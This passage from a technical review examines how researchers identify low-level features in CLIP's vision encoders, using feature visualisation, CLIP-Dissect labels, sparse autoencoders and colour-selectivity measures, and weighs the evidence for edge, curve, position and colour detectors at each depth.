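Each $r_k$ is a random alteration that shifts the image, adds noise, and rescales and offsets each colour channel. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The sum over patches rewards an image that repeats the preferred pattern everywhere. The random scaling factor for each colour channel lies between about 0.37 and 2.7, so the final image has to activate the unit across many colour versions. This may help make shapes clearer, but it makes the image weak evidence of the exact hue a unit prefers.

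The choice of unit strongly affected the pictures. Those for MLP neurons were informative, and showed edges and textures in early layers. Those for single coordinates of the queries, keys and values showed high-frequency patterns, with little difference between early and late layers. Ghiasi and colleagues think this is because the model packs too much information into those 768 coordinates, compared with the MLP's 3,072. Another possible reason is that queries, keys and values lack the MLP's coordinate-wise non-linear function, so their features have less reason to line up with single coordinates. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

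Ghiasi and colleagues show each generated image next to the photograph that activates the neuron most and a map of where in the photograph the activation occurs. For one neuron in layer 5, the generated image looked like gravel, and the top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road. Without the map, one might have concluded that the neuron responds to lizards, but the map was bright on the pebbles and dark on the lizard.

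Most of their examples come from a ViT-B/16 classifier, but they also applied the method to CLIP and concluded that its neurons respond to semantic concepts rather than visual features. Their most detailed example, a neuron for death and morbidity, is from layer 10, a late layer, so it isn't evidence that CLIP's early layers lack simple features.

### Can a generated image be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, attacked feature visualisation from several sides, using InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 classifier. They began by building a network that deceives it. Let $F$ be a neuron for feathers and $D$ one for doughnuts, and let $E$ be a small added classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. With a large constant $k$, their circuit amounts to

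$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F-k(1-E))$$

On a photograph, the left-hand term is 0 and $A$ equals $F$, so the new neuron responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, the right-hand term is 0 and $A$ equals $D$, so the picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer such a circuit, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They did not need a classifier in the ResNet, because generated images activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do. They added filters that stay inactive below that level, which made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

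Nobody expects CLIP to contain a hidden circuit of this kind, but the trick proves that a unit can respond differently to generated images and to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether this happens in an ordinary network. They generated images for the output neurons of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the generated images scored close to 0, which means that a generated image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose only in the last third.

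This is strong evidence against using a generated cat to explain how the network recognises cats. It is less direct evidence about edges and curves, because all the generated images in the test were for output neurons, and a picture can show a cat with quite different low-level features from those in a photograph. Researchers would need to repeat the test on early neurons before drawing the same conclusion about them.

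The theoretical part of the paper does reach the simple case. It asks what someone can predict about a function after learning only its highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, no method of prediction can guarantee anything better than always guessing halfway between the two values. Even a linear filter isn't safe. Take two filters on an image of two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

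$$f(x)=x_1+x_2,\qquad g(x)=1.9x_1+0.1x_2$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 2 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so feature visualisation gives identical results for them. The images show the sign of each weight but not its size, so they don't show that $f$ gives 1 and $g$ gives 0.1 when only the second pixel is white.

These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show that they are common in trained networks. Researchers can easily avoid the problem for a first-layer filter by reading its weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. The work on curve detectors meets that standard well, because the Circuits team also used photographs, drawings, weights and a hand-built copy of the circuit. For transformers, researchers have largely gone back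 to real images. The residual replacement paper describes generated images as less effective and harder to interpret.

### Labels in words

Inspecting images by eye is slow, so researchers have written several programs to name neurons automatically. Network Dissection, an early one, needs images in which people have labelled every pixel. It marks the places where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the region labelled, say, "red". If the overlap is more than 4% of their combined area, the neuron counts as a red detector. The method is good at finding simple properties, but it can only find properties that have been labelled.

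CLIP-Dissect removes the need for labelled pixels by using CLIP as the judge. It takes three steps:

1. Encode $N$ images and $M$ words with CLIP, and store the dot product of every image vector with every word vector in a table $P$.
2. Run the same images through the network under study, and record each neuron's activation, averaged over all positions in the image.
3. For each neuron, pick the word whose column in $P$ best matches the neuron's activations.

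For the match, plain cosine similarity does badly, apparently because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng instead define a score that uses only the neuron's 100 top images:

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{i}\log\bigl(1+w_i\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\bigr)-\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP gives to word $t$ for image $x_i$, out of all the words on the list. The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. A word that doesn't fit the top image at all lowers the sum by about 6.2, and one that doesn't fit the hundredth lowers it by about 3.5, so one odd image can't rule a word out. The term $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the layer's neurons on average, so a word that would suit almost any neuron scores low.

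The score was tested on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, where the correct label is the name of the class. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, the method was right 95% of the time, compared with 15.9% with cosine similarity. Hidden neurons have no predefined correct label, so raters recruited online judged the labels instead. They gave them an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. First-layer labels scored highest, at 3.83 and 3.90 in the two networks.

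The method often gets colours right, but it tends to label low-level features with the objects or scenes they appear in. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labelled a neuron that probably detects blue "underwater", as human annotators had also done, and a stripe neuron "zebra". It also failed to identify a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, it labelled several neurons for blues and greens "snorkeling". The method averages over positions, which discards where in the image a neuron responds, so it can't separate the stripes from the zebra.

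The other obstacle is vocabulary. The standard list of the 20,000 most common English words includes "stripes" and "green" but has no single word for an edge at 30 degrees that is darker on its left. A researcher can add phrases to the list, but CLIP must then match each phrase to the right pictures. It may not do this well for edge angles, because captions rarely mention them. The residual replacement paper describes some features, such as curve and position detectors, with small drawings, because these are often clearer than any short phrase.

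Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on networks trained on ImageNet and on photographs of places. Applying it to CLIP's own neurons would be circular, because the label would depend on the final output of the model it is supposed to explain. If CLIP tends to confuse blue with underwater scenes, the same confusion may affect both the neuron and its label, making the label look better supported than it is. The label would still show which text concepts CLIP matches more strongly to images that activate the neuron, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that the neuron detects that property in the image. Using a different image-and-text model to choose the labels, which the method allows, would reduce the problem, although models trained on similar captions may make similar mistakes.

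### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods describe a unit after someone has chosen it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply the units. The residual replacement paper uses a variety called TopK. Let $x$ be a token's vector at some layer, with 768 numbers in ViT-B/16. The SAE computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for each feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to 0. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the $k$ chosen directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant vector $b$. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$.

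To illustrate the procedure, suppose each token has two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0) for a vertical line, (0, 1) for a horizontal line and (0.6, 0.8) for a corner. Let $k=1$ and $b=0$, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder.

| Token | Upright line | Level line | Corner | Rebuilt token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0 |
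| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | (0.576, 0.768) | 0.078 |

The SAE rebuilds the first two tokens exactly, one from the upright line and the other from the corner. It also rebuilds the last token from the corner, but the result is slightly too weak and points in slightly the wrong direction, so 7.8% of the token's squared length is lost. The researchers call this proportion the fraction of variance unexplained and accepted only SAEs that kept it below 15%.

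The full training loss has a second part:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert (x-\hat{x})-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

Some features stop ranking among the top $k$ and would otherwise receive no further training signal. The vector $\hat{e}$ approximates the remaining error using only these dead features, which lets them continue training. In one openly available SAE for CLIP, about 26% of the 81,920 features never activate.

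Stevens and colleagues use an older variety of sparse autoencoder, which uses a ReLU instead of TopK and adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_i z_i$ on the total activation. The penalty encourages sparsity but also shrinks every activation. If a single feature of true strength 1 is present, the best value of $z$ minimises $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which gives $z=1-\lambda/2$, or 0.9 when $\lambda=0.2$. TopK avoids this shrinkage, but it uses as many features for a patch of empty sky as for one of crowded street.

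Researchers who want to study CLIP no longer have to train their own SAEs. Joseph and colleagues' Prisma library includes more than 80, covering every layer of base-sized CLIP and DINO transformers. It also has transcoders for CLIP, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also comes with trained SAEs and code. Stevens and colleagues offer code and interactive demonstrations, including some for 24,576 CLIP features.

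### Are the features clearer than neurons?

The residual replacement paper tested this with SAEs trained on three transformers: a classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 displays at random, some of SAE features and some of raw neurons, and rated them without knowing which were which. They scored "yes, interpretable" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and wrote a short explanation for each rating. Because they might have been too eager to see patterns, they also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field, who each spent about two hours on the same task.

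Both groups rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer. Early and late layers tended to score higher than the middle ones, where the researchers found features for things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. The result is best read as evidence about vision transformers in general rather than CLIP in particular.

A high rating means a person saw something in common among the top patches. It doesn't show whether the person's explanation predicts the feature's response to new images, or whether later layers use the feature. A feature can also look more consistent than it is, because the display includes only the patches that activate it most strongly.

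Monosemanticity scores replace the raters with a separate image encoder. If $a_i$ is a feature's activation on image $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity that the other encoder finds between images $i$ and $j$, the score is

$$M=\frac{\sum_{i<j}a_i a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}a_i a_j}$$

A feature's score is high when the images that activate it resemble one another. An accurate low-level feature can therefore get a low score. For example, a perfect detector of horizontal lines will respond to shelves, ships and flags, so it will score low if the encoder used to compare the images groups them by subject. Comparing patches instead of whole images should help, provided that the encoder represents lines at all.

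### Do SAEs find the model's own features?

A feature that is easy to interpret may still be an artifact of the SAE. Two results from language models support this concern, and the residual replacement paper cites both among the known limitations of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* that the features an SAE learns vary with its random starting weights. Leask and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* that there is no single right set of features for an SAE to find.

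The toy tokens show how both can happen. If we remove the corner feature and set $k=2$, the SAE rebuilds all three tokens exactly from vertical and horizontal lines. Its reconstruction error is lower than that of the SAE with three features, but it represents a corner as two lines instead of giving it a separate feature. With $k=2$, any two perpendicular directions would also rebuild every possible token in the plane, so two training runs could end with different pairs and equal errors. A tighter limit on the number of active features narrows the choice, but the researcher sets that limit and so partly decides whether the SAE represents a corner as one feature or two.

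One reply is to stop asking for a unique set and to ask whether a given feature has the predicted effect on the model. Stevens and colleagues propose a procedure for this. They encode a token, note the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, change the activation of one feature, decode the result, and add the missing part back. The steps reduce to a simple formula. If $w_i$ is the feature's direction and its activation changes from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the new token is

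$$x'=x+(z_i'-z_i)\,w_i$$

Because the SAE's reconstruction error is added back, an imperfect SAE doesn't itself change the model's output, so any change must come from the edit. Stevens and colleagues report that editing features for bird markings in vision transformers changed the predicted species as expected. In a task that labels every part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the rest. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that suppressing selected features in CLIP made it less dependent on the background in pictures of birds and less easily misled by words written on objects. Edits to the middle layers worked best.

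The formula also shows why a successful edit doesn't establish that the network treats the chosen direction as a unit. The edit moves the token along that direction, but moving it along any other direction would probably have some effect too. A successful edit therefore shows only that the direction matters to the output.

The residual replacement paper compared SAE features with neurons by keeping only the most important units in CLIP, fixing the others at typical values, and measuring how much of the evidence for the chosen class survived. Averaged over selections of different sizes, SAE features preserved 82.3% of the evidence and neurons preserved 32.4%, with both selected by the same method. Randomly chosen features preserved 27.0%. SAE features are evidently a much more compact description of what CLIP computes than neurons are, even if other sets of features would do as well. The 82.3%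 figure somewhat overstates how well they do, because the selection may also include the part of the token that the SAE failed to rebuild, which nobody has interpreted.

These objections are easier to answer for low-level features than for most others. It is hard to tell which features correspond when two SAEs divide up "dog" differently. But if both contain edge detectors, an experimenter can draw edges at every angle, plot the tuning curves and compare them directly. Gorton did something close to this for InceptionV1, using drawn curves to compare SAE features with the known curve neurons.

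## Which low-level features appear in CLIP, and at what depth?

All the information a CLIP transformer has about an image passes through the patch embedding, a bank of linear filters that turns each patch into a token. These filters act directly on pixels, so anyone with the weights can draw them as small colour pictures. Features in later layers can't be drawn this simply, so researchers rely on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and automatic labels.

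### The first filters

Write the patch embedding as a matrix $E$ with one filter per row. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected one of their own vision transformers, ViT-L/32, they displayed the principal components of the filters, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. If we ignore the usual step of subtracting the average filter, the components come from writing the matrix as

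$$E=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $v_k$ is a pattern the size of a patch, $\sigma_k$ is its strength, and $u_k$ is the direction in the token that represents it. The embedding of a patch $x$ is $\sum_k \sigma_k (v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$, so the network measures how much of each pattern the patch contains, and patterns with a large $\sigma_k$ influence the token most.

Components are worth examining because the patterns $v_k$ and their strengths stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. Such a rotation makes every filter look different, though it needn't change what the model computes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues thought the leading components of ViT-L/32 looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. The components show what information enters the model, but they reveal little about which patterns the model represents as units, because a set of edge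 filters placed at many positions can have much the same principal components as a set of plain waves.

The closest thing to such a display for CLIP is in *CLIPPO* (2022), which proposes a model that processes captions as pictures of text. For comparison, the researchers trained their own version of CLIP, called CLIP\*, with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. They plotted the top 30 components of each model's patch embedding and found those of CLIP\* similar to the ones Dosovitskiy and colleagues had shown for a model trained on labelled images. Learning from captions therefore seems to change the first filters little, at least by eye. Learning from pictures of text gave CLIPPO's components more fine horizontal patterns, which became more pronounced as the share of pure text in the training data grew. The researchers speculate that these patterns help to represent letters at varying horizontal positions.

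*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows complete filters, rather than components, from a convolutional network that also begins by cutting the image into patches. Many look like Gabor filters, others like colourful blobs or rough edge detectors, and some like noise. The paper warns against reading too much into any of the filters. A non-linear function directly follows the patch embedding in that network, so there is more reason to expect single filters to be meaningful there than in CLIP.

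No published work seems to directly show the first filters in OpenAI's own CLIP models, although OpenAI has released the weights. Displaying them would show little for the ResNet versions, because those filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, too few for a Gabor filter with several stripes. For the transformer versions, doing so would be quick and useful.

### Sorting 6,600 features by hand

The most thorough survey of what comes after the patch embedding is in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. From the SAEs that they had trained on a supervised classifier, DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B/16, its researchers annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. This works out at 11 layers and 2,200 features for each model. The researchers looked at the images and patches that activated a feature most, wrote down what they had in common, cross-checked one another's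 interpretations, and put each feature into one of eleven categories:

| Category | What the top patches or images share |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape within a patch, such as a circle |
| Colour | A consistent colour or an abrupt change of colour |
| Texture | A repeating texture or pattern |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows there |
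| Background | The whole area outside the main object |
| Object | A concrete thing or part of one, such as sky or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A consistent meaning, even if no single word fits it |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual similarity that fits no other category |
| Polysemantic | Several groups with different meanings |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing recognisable |

Edges have no category of their own. A detector for a boundary between red and green would probably count as "colour", and a curve detector counts as "line". So we can't work out how many edge detectors a layer has from its shares of "line" and "colour".

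In the classifier, colours and lines were common in the early layers, while objects and other meaningful categories predominated in the later ones. The paper describes the pattern in CLIP and DINOv2 as similar, but gives their shares only as charts. With 200 features per layer, a share of 10% has a margin of sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way, so the sample can establish the broad trend but not small differences between models. All three models have the same basic architecture but differ in their training, so the similarity suggests that a transformer can develop this order with or without captions.

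The appendix has examples from CLIP for all nine categories that have a recognisable meaning. It also names particular CLIP features while tracing how the model recognises a mobile phone, a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope. Together with two further case studies, these give a rough picture of CLIP at each depth. The paper counts layers from 0:

| CLIP layers | Features that the paper names |
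|---|---|
| 0–1 | Backgrounds around a ball, a clock and an oscilloscope |
| 2 | The texture of a tennis ball, a colour |
| 3 | Uniform blue, a curve, the bottom of the image |
| 4 | The edges on both sides of a ball, its lower edge |
| 5–6 | A round object, several round objects, numbers, a keypad |
| 7–8 | Tick marks, a ball, a device with buttons, a round clock |
| 9–10 | A tennis ball's stripes, a red line, clocks, phones |

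The researchers selected these features for their importance to particular images, so they are not a random sample. Their names also depend partly on those images. A "background" feature in layer 0 presumably responds to something like a smooth, empty patch, since the network has done too little processing by then to identify the main object. Simple features can also occur late. Layer 9 has a feature for the red line attached to the oscilloscope, and layer 10 has one for wires.

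CLIP's early layers contain simple visual features, so Ghiasi and colleagues' conclusion that its neurons respond to semantic concepts instead of visual features can't be true of the whole network.

### Corners and curves

A detector for L-shaped corners in layer 0 of the classifier misses any corner that the patch grid divides. Suppose the detector needs a whole corner 8 pixels wide and 8 pixels high. Such a corner fits inside a 16-pixel patch at 9 of the 16 possible horizontal offsets and 9 of the 16 vertical ones, so the detector will find a randomly placed corner about 32% of the time. For a corner 4 pixels wide and high, the figure is 66%.

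The model could have joined the two halves of a divided corner, because the SAE analyses the layer's output, after attention has been able to move information between patches. It evidently didn't do so for this feature. Other features may respond to the halves, and later layers may combine them, but the paper doesn't test either possibility.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some early attention heads in vision transformers attend mainly to nearby patches. This local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, which put a ResNet before the transformer, and they suggest that these heads do a job similar to that of early convolutional layers. If so, a transformer has to learn through attention part of what InceptionV1 gets from overlapping filters.

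To test curve features, the residual replacement paper adapted the tuning curves that the Circuits team had used on InceptionV1. The researchers drew images with a curve in every patch, and varied the angle and curvature. For each angle, they recorded a feature's strongest response across all patches and curvatures. Every curve feature they tested in the classifier's second layer responded to curves near a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle.

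This is good evidence that a transformer can develop a family of rotated curve detectors without convolution, but it is weaker than the evidence for InceptionV1 in a few ways. Because the plot shows the maximum over patches and curvatures, a feature that responds to a single curvature in a single place would look the same as one that responds to many curvatures everywhere. The curves also had to fit inside a patch, so they are more like the tiny curves detected in InceptionV1's third layer than the curves with a 60-pixel radius that its well-known detectors respond to. For InceptionV1, the Circuits team also sorted photographs without seeing the activations and rebuilt the detectors by hand, which nobody has yet done for a transformer's curve features.

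The paper measured the tuning curves in the supervised classifier. Its only CLIP results are in the appendix, which shows one curve feature in layer 3 and the earlier features that activate it. CLIP's transformer therefore has at least one curve detector, but the paper doesn't show whether its curve features cover every angle, as the classifier's do. The experiment would be easy to repeat on CLIP, since it needs only drawings and an SAE.

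### Position detectors

A transformer also represents where in the image each patch lies, a simple property for which the Circuits team described no neurons in InceptionV1. This information comes from the position embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in ViT-L/32, patches had similar position embeddings if they were close together or in the same row or column. The model started with no information about how the patches fit together, so it must have learned the grid from the images.

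To find position features automatically, the residual replacement paper measures how much a patch's location reveals about whether a feature is active there. Let $f_p$ be the share of images in which the feature is active at patch $p$, $f$ its share over all patches, and $T$ the number of patches. The mutual information is

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

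If the feature is equally common everywhere, every $f_p$ equals $f$ and the result is 0. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05. Some invented features for a grid of 14 by 14 patches show how the test behaves, with natural logarithms:

| When the feature is active | Score | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Always in one row, never elsewhere | 0.257 | Yes |
| Always in one patch, never elsewhere | 0.032 | No |
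| Always in two patches, never elsewhere | 0.057 | Yes |
| 60% of the time in the upper half, 40% in the lower | 0.020 | No |
| 40% of the time in the upper half, 5% in the lower | 0.097 | Yes |

A perfect detector for a single patch narrowly fails because it is active so rarely that knowing the location can add little information about whether it is active. The bottom row is a more serious problem because its numbers could easily come from a feature for sky, which is related to position only because photographs usually have the sky at the top. The paper's definition requires a positional feature to ignore the content of the image, but the score doesn't check this. The paper reports that position detectors were clearly separated from other features and that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, so there are unlikely to be many such errors. Showing the model blank images or upside-down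 photographs would settle whether a feature responds to position or content.

In the classifier, early position features covered particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers they covered larger and vaguer areas, probably because attention had mixed information from different places. Together, they covered the whole image. The case study's only CLIP example, in the appendix, is a layer 3 feature for the bottom of the image and a layer 4 feature for a background in that place.

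*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports separate evidence that CLIP retains some spatial information. SAEs trained on the patches of CLIP ViT-B/32 used about 300 to 700 features per patch, with more at the centre of the image than at the edges, and this difference persisted up to the last layer. The individual position features are better evidence, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and central patches may need more features simply because they show more.

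### Labelling neurons with words

Hand annotation is slow and depends on the annotators' judgement. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) automated the task with CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the best word for a neuron. The researchers applied it to four transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, CLIP, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in missing parts of images. Each model has 12 layers, and they took the 768 MLP outputs from each layer. CLIP-Dissect compared these neurons' responses to 113,305 images with a list of 20,000 common English words.

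Many neurons have no good label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose match score with their label was above the layer's average. For CLIP, this threshold averaged 0.17, with a spread of 0.03 between layers, and about 309 of the 768 neurons in each layer passed. They sorted the labels into categories with the help of two chatbots and corrected the result by hand. Of the 1,450 words used as labels in any of the models, 45 were colours, 74 were textures or materials, and 449 were objects or machines.

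In all four models, colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and became less common later but didn't disappear. Objects, animals and plants started with a small share and were dominant by the end. Labels were also repeated much more in the early layers, which had fewer than 100 different labels, about half as many as the late layers. In the first layer of the classifier, 19 neurons had the label "green".

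CLIP followed this trend, but it had the largest share of neurons labelled with objects and machines in most layers. In its late layers, about 25% of the labelled neurons had words for activities, such as golf or cooking, far more than in the other models. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest this is because captions often mention what people are doing, which seems likely. CLIP thus differs from the other models mainly in its late layers, and its early layers are much like theirs.

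Dorszewski and colleagues also ran an analysis that doesn't depend on words. They took the five images that most activated each neuron and used a separate network, trained on human ratings, to estimate the images' visual complexity. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in CLIP, the classifier and the MAE. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, fell slightly and rose again at the end.

Dorszewski and colleagues also ran the analysis on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found the same progression from colours through textures to objects. Convolution partly imposes this order, but a transformer can attend to the whole image from its first layer, so something else must explain why simple properties come first there. They suggest that complex concepts need several successive non-linear steps, regardless of how much of the image a layer can access.

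The labels for CLIP's neurons are partly circular because they were generated with CLIP itself. The same trend in other models offers some support, but their labels also came from CLIP. The MLP outputs are also an odd choice of unit, because no non-linear function acts on them one coordinate at a time, so there is little reason to expect each coordinate to represent a single property. Finally, because the threshold is the layer's own average, a good part of every layer will pass even if most of its labels are poor, so the similar number of labelled neurons in each layer doesn't show that all layers are equally easy to interpret.

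### Where the two surveys agree

| | *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | Dorszewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | SAE feature | MLP output |
| Units labelled in CLIP | About 2,200 | About 3,700 |
| Who or what chose the label | Researchers | CLIP, from a list of words |
| Categories for lines and shapes | Yes | No |
| Category for position | Yes | No |

Both surveys find that CLIP and the other transformers represent simple properties in earlier layers and objects in later ones. The surveys use different units and labelling methods and have different weaknesses, so their agreement is the best evidence for this trend.

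The studies can't agree about edges because Dorszewski and colleagues have no category for them. Their textures and materials include words like "dotted" and "woven", which might cover a few detectors of repeated lines. A detector for a single edge would probably get a poor label and be excluded, or be labelled as an object. CLIP-Dissect also reduces a neuron's response to one number per image, which favours properties that can fill an image, such as colour, over a line in one corner. The dominance of colour in the first layer may therefore be partly a product of the method. The study shows that colour features are common early on, but it can't show that they outnumber edge features.

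Its count of colours could also be too low, since a blue neuron with a label like "snorkeling" would count as an activity.

A layer can preserve a property that no neuron has as its label, because a label describes only what a neuron responds to most strongly. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) examines whole layers in four models, which don't include CLIP. It uses 900 images in nine groups of 100. The images in a group have a similar value of one simple property, such as how much the pixels vary, which is low for smooth images and high for rough textures. If a layer depends heavily on these properties, images from the same group should have similar vectors. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours came from its own group. If each image belonged to only one group, about 11% would do so by chance.

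The share fell sharply in later layers of the two models trained on labelled images, but stayed high until late in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict pixels. Dorszewski and colleagues found almost no colour labels in DINOv2's last layer. Both results can be true, because a layer may encode colour or texture in a combination of neurons that are each labelled as objects. The near absence of colour labels at the end of CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

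### What PatchSAE found in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP's own late features in more detail. Its autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and takes as input all the tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 after the 11th of its 12 layers. Many of the features respond to objects or their parts, such as hens and dogs' noses. Others respond to simple colors or patterns, including yellow and the mesh of a net, and one responds to the printed word "milk". A map of each feature's activity shows which patches activate it. For example, the map for the yellow feature highlights yellow flowers and leaves the rest of the picture dark.

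To sort through so many features, Lim and colleagues used the class labels of ImageNet. Let $p_c$ be the share of a feature's total activation that comes from images of class $c$. The label entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activation comes from one class, and 3.0 (with natural logarithms) if it is spread evenly over 20 classes. A simple feature such as blue should have high entropy, because blue things belong to many classes. A general dog feature should too, because ImageNet has many breeds. To tell them apart, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* proposes in its appendix to also use the standard deviation of the class numbers. ImageNet's numbering follows a hierarchy of word meanings, so dog breeds have nearby numbers, while blue things are scattered over the whole range. High values of both measures suggest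 that a feature is low-level, but many features that seem to mean nothing also have high entropy, so someone still has to look at the images.

The same appendix compares SAEs from four layers, using one patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. In layer 11, the three most active features represented the bridge as an object. In layers 5 and 8, the top three responded to its triangular shape. Those in layer 2 were harder to interpret and seemed to depend only on the chosen patch.

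This is only one patch of one photograph, though it fits the trend. The poor result for layer 2 seems to conflict with the annotation study, which found early features consistently interpretable. The results probably differ because Lim and colleagues chose example images by a feature's activity over the whole image, while the annotators also looked at single patches. Lim and colleagues also tuned their training settings on layer 11 and then used them for all four layers.

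Features appear in the same order in a larger CLIP model. For *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on six layers of CLIP's 24-layer transformer, from layer 2 to layer 22. The early layers captured position, colour and simple textures, the middle layers objects, and the late layers scenes. This evidence also comes from looking at examples, but it places position among the earliest features in CLIP itself, whereas the annotation study tested position systematically only in a classifier.

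PatchSAE's blue feature sits one layer from the end, which complicates the idea that simple properties belong to the early layers. It responds both to blue things and to images that contain the word "blue", much like the yellow neuron that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP's ResNet. A feature that covers both the colour and its name can appear only after the model has recognised the word.

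## How does CLIP represent colour?

Many of CLIP's early neurons respond to colours, and at least one late feature also responds to a colour's printed name. To find out how CLIP connects colours with their names, Arias and colleagues studied a version with a ResNet image encoder. They measured how much its neurons depend on colour, tested whether the model could name colours, and looked for neurons that might explain its mistakes.

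### How much a neuron depends on colour

To calculate a neuron's colour selectivity index, the experimenter finds the 100 image patches that activate it most, turns them grey, and measures the activations again. If $w_j$ is the activation on patch $j$ in colour and $w'_j$ the activation on its grey copy, the index is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\sum_j w'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An edge detector whose activations total 80 in colour and 76 in grey scores 0.05, while a red detector that drops from 80 to 20 scores 0.75. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), which uses the index to compare ways of training image encoders, counts a neuron as highly colour-selective above 0.25 and as basically colour-blind below 0.1.

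The index can't identify detectors for white, grey or black. Their top patches have little colour to remove, so they score about 0, as an edge detector does. This is unfortunate because CLIP is worst at naming these colours.

Arias and colleagues found that colour selectivity was distributed over CLIP's layers much as in image classifiers, but was slightly lower overall. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that in one such classifier, VGG-M, 40% of neurons were colour-selective in the first layer, 30% in the second and about 20% in deeper ones. These percentages come from an older index, based on the colours in an average of each neuron's top patches, so they aren't directly comparable with results from the newer index.

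Arias and colleagues also compared the hues that CLIP's colour-selective neurons prefer with the hues in ImageNet, and found a correlation of 0.965. They took this as a sign that the neurons had kept preferences from initial training on ImageNet. They thought colour selectivity might be lower because later training on captions turned some colour neurons into pattern neurons for reading.

But Radford and colleagues did not first train CLIP on ImageNet, so there were no ImageNet colour neurons to convert. Learning to read may still take up neurons that a classifier would use for colour. To test this, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether their training images contain text.

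A simpler explanation for the correlation is that the test patches themselves came from ImageNet. If ImageNet has more orange patches than red or yellow ones, a neuron that responds equally to all three colours will have more orange patches in its top 100 and will appear to prefer orange. CLIP's own training images probably have similar hues, since most large collections of photographs contain plenty of skin, wood and sky. Repeating the measurement on images with a very different mix of hues would show how much of the preference comes from CLIP rather than from the test images.

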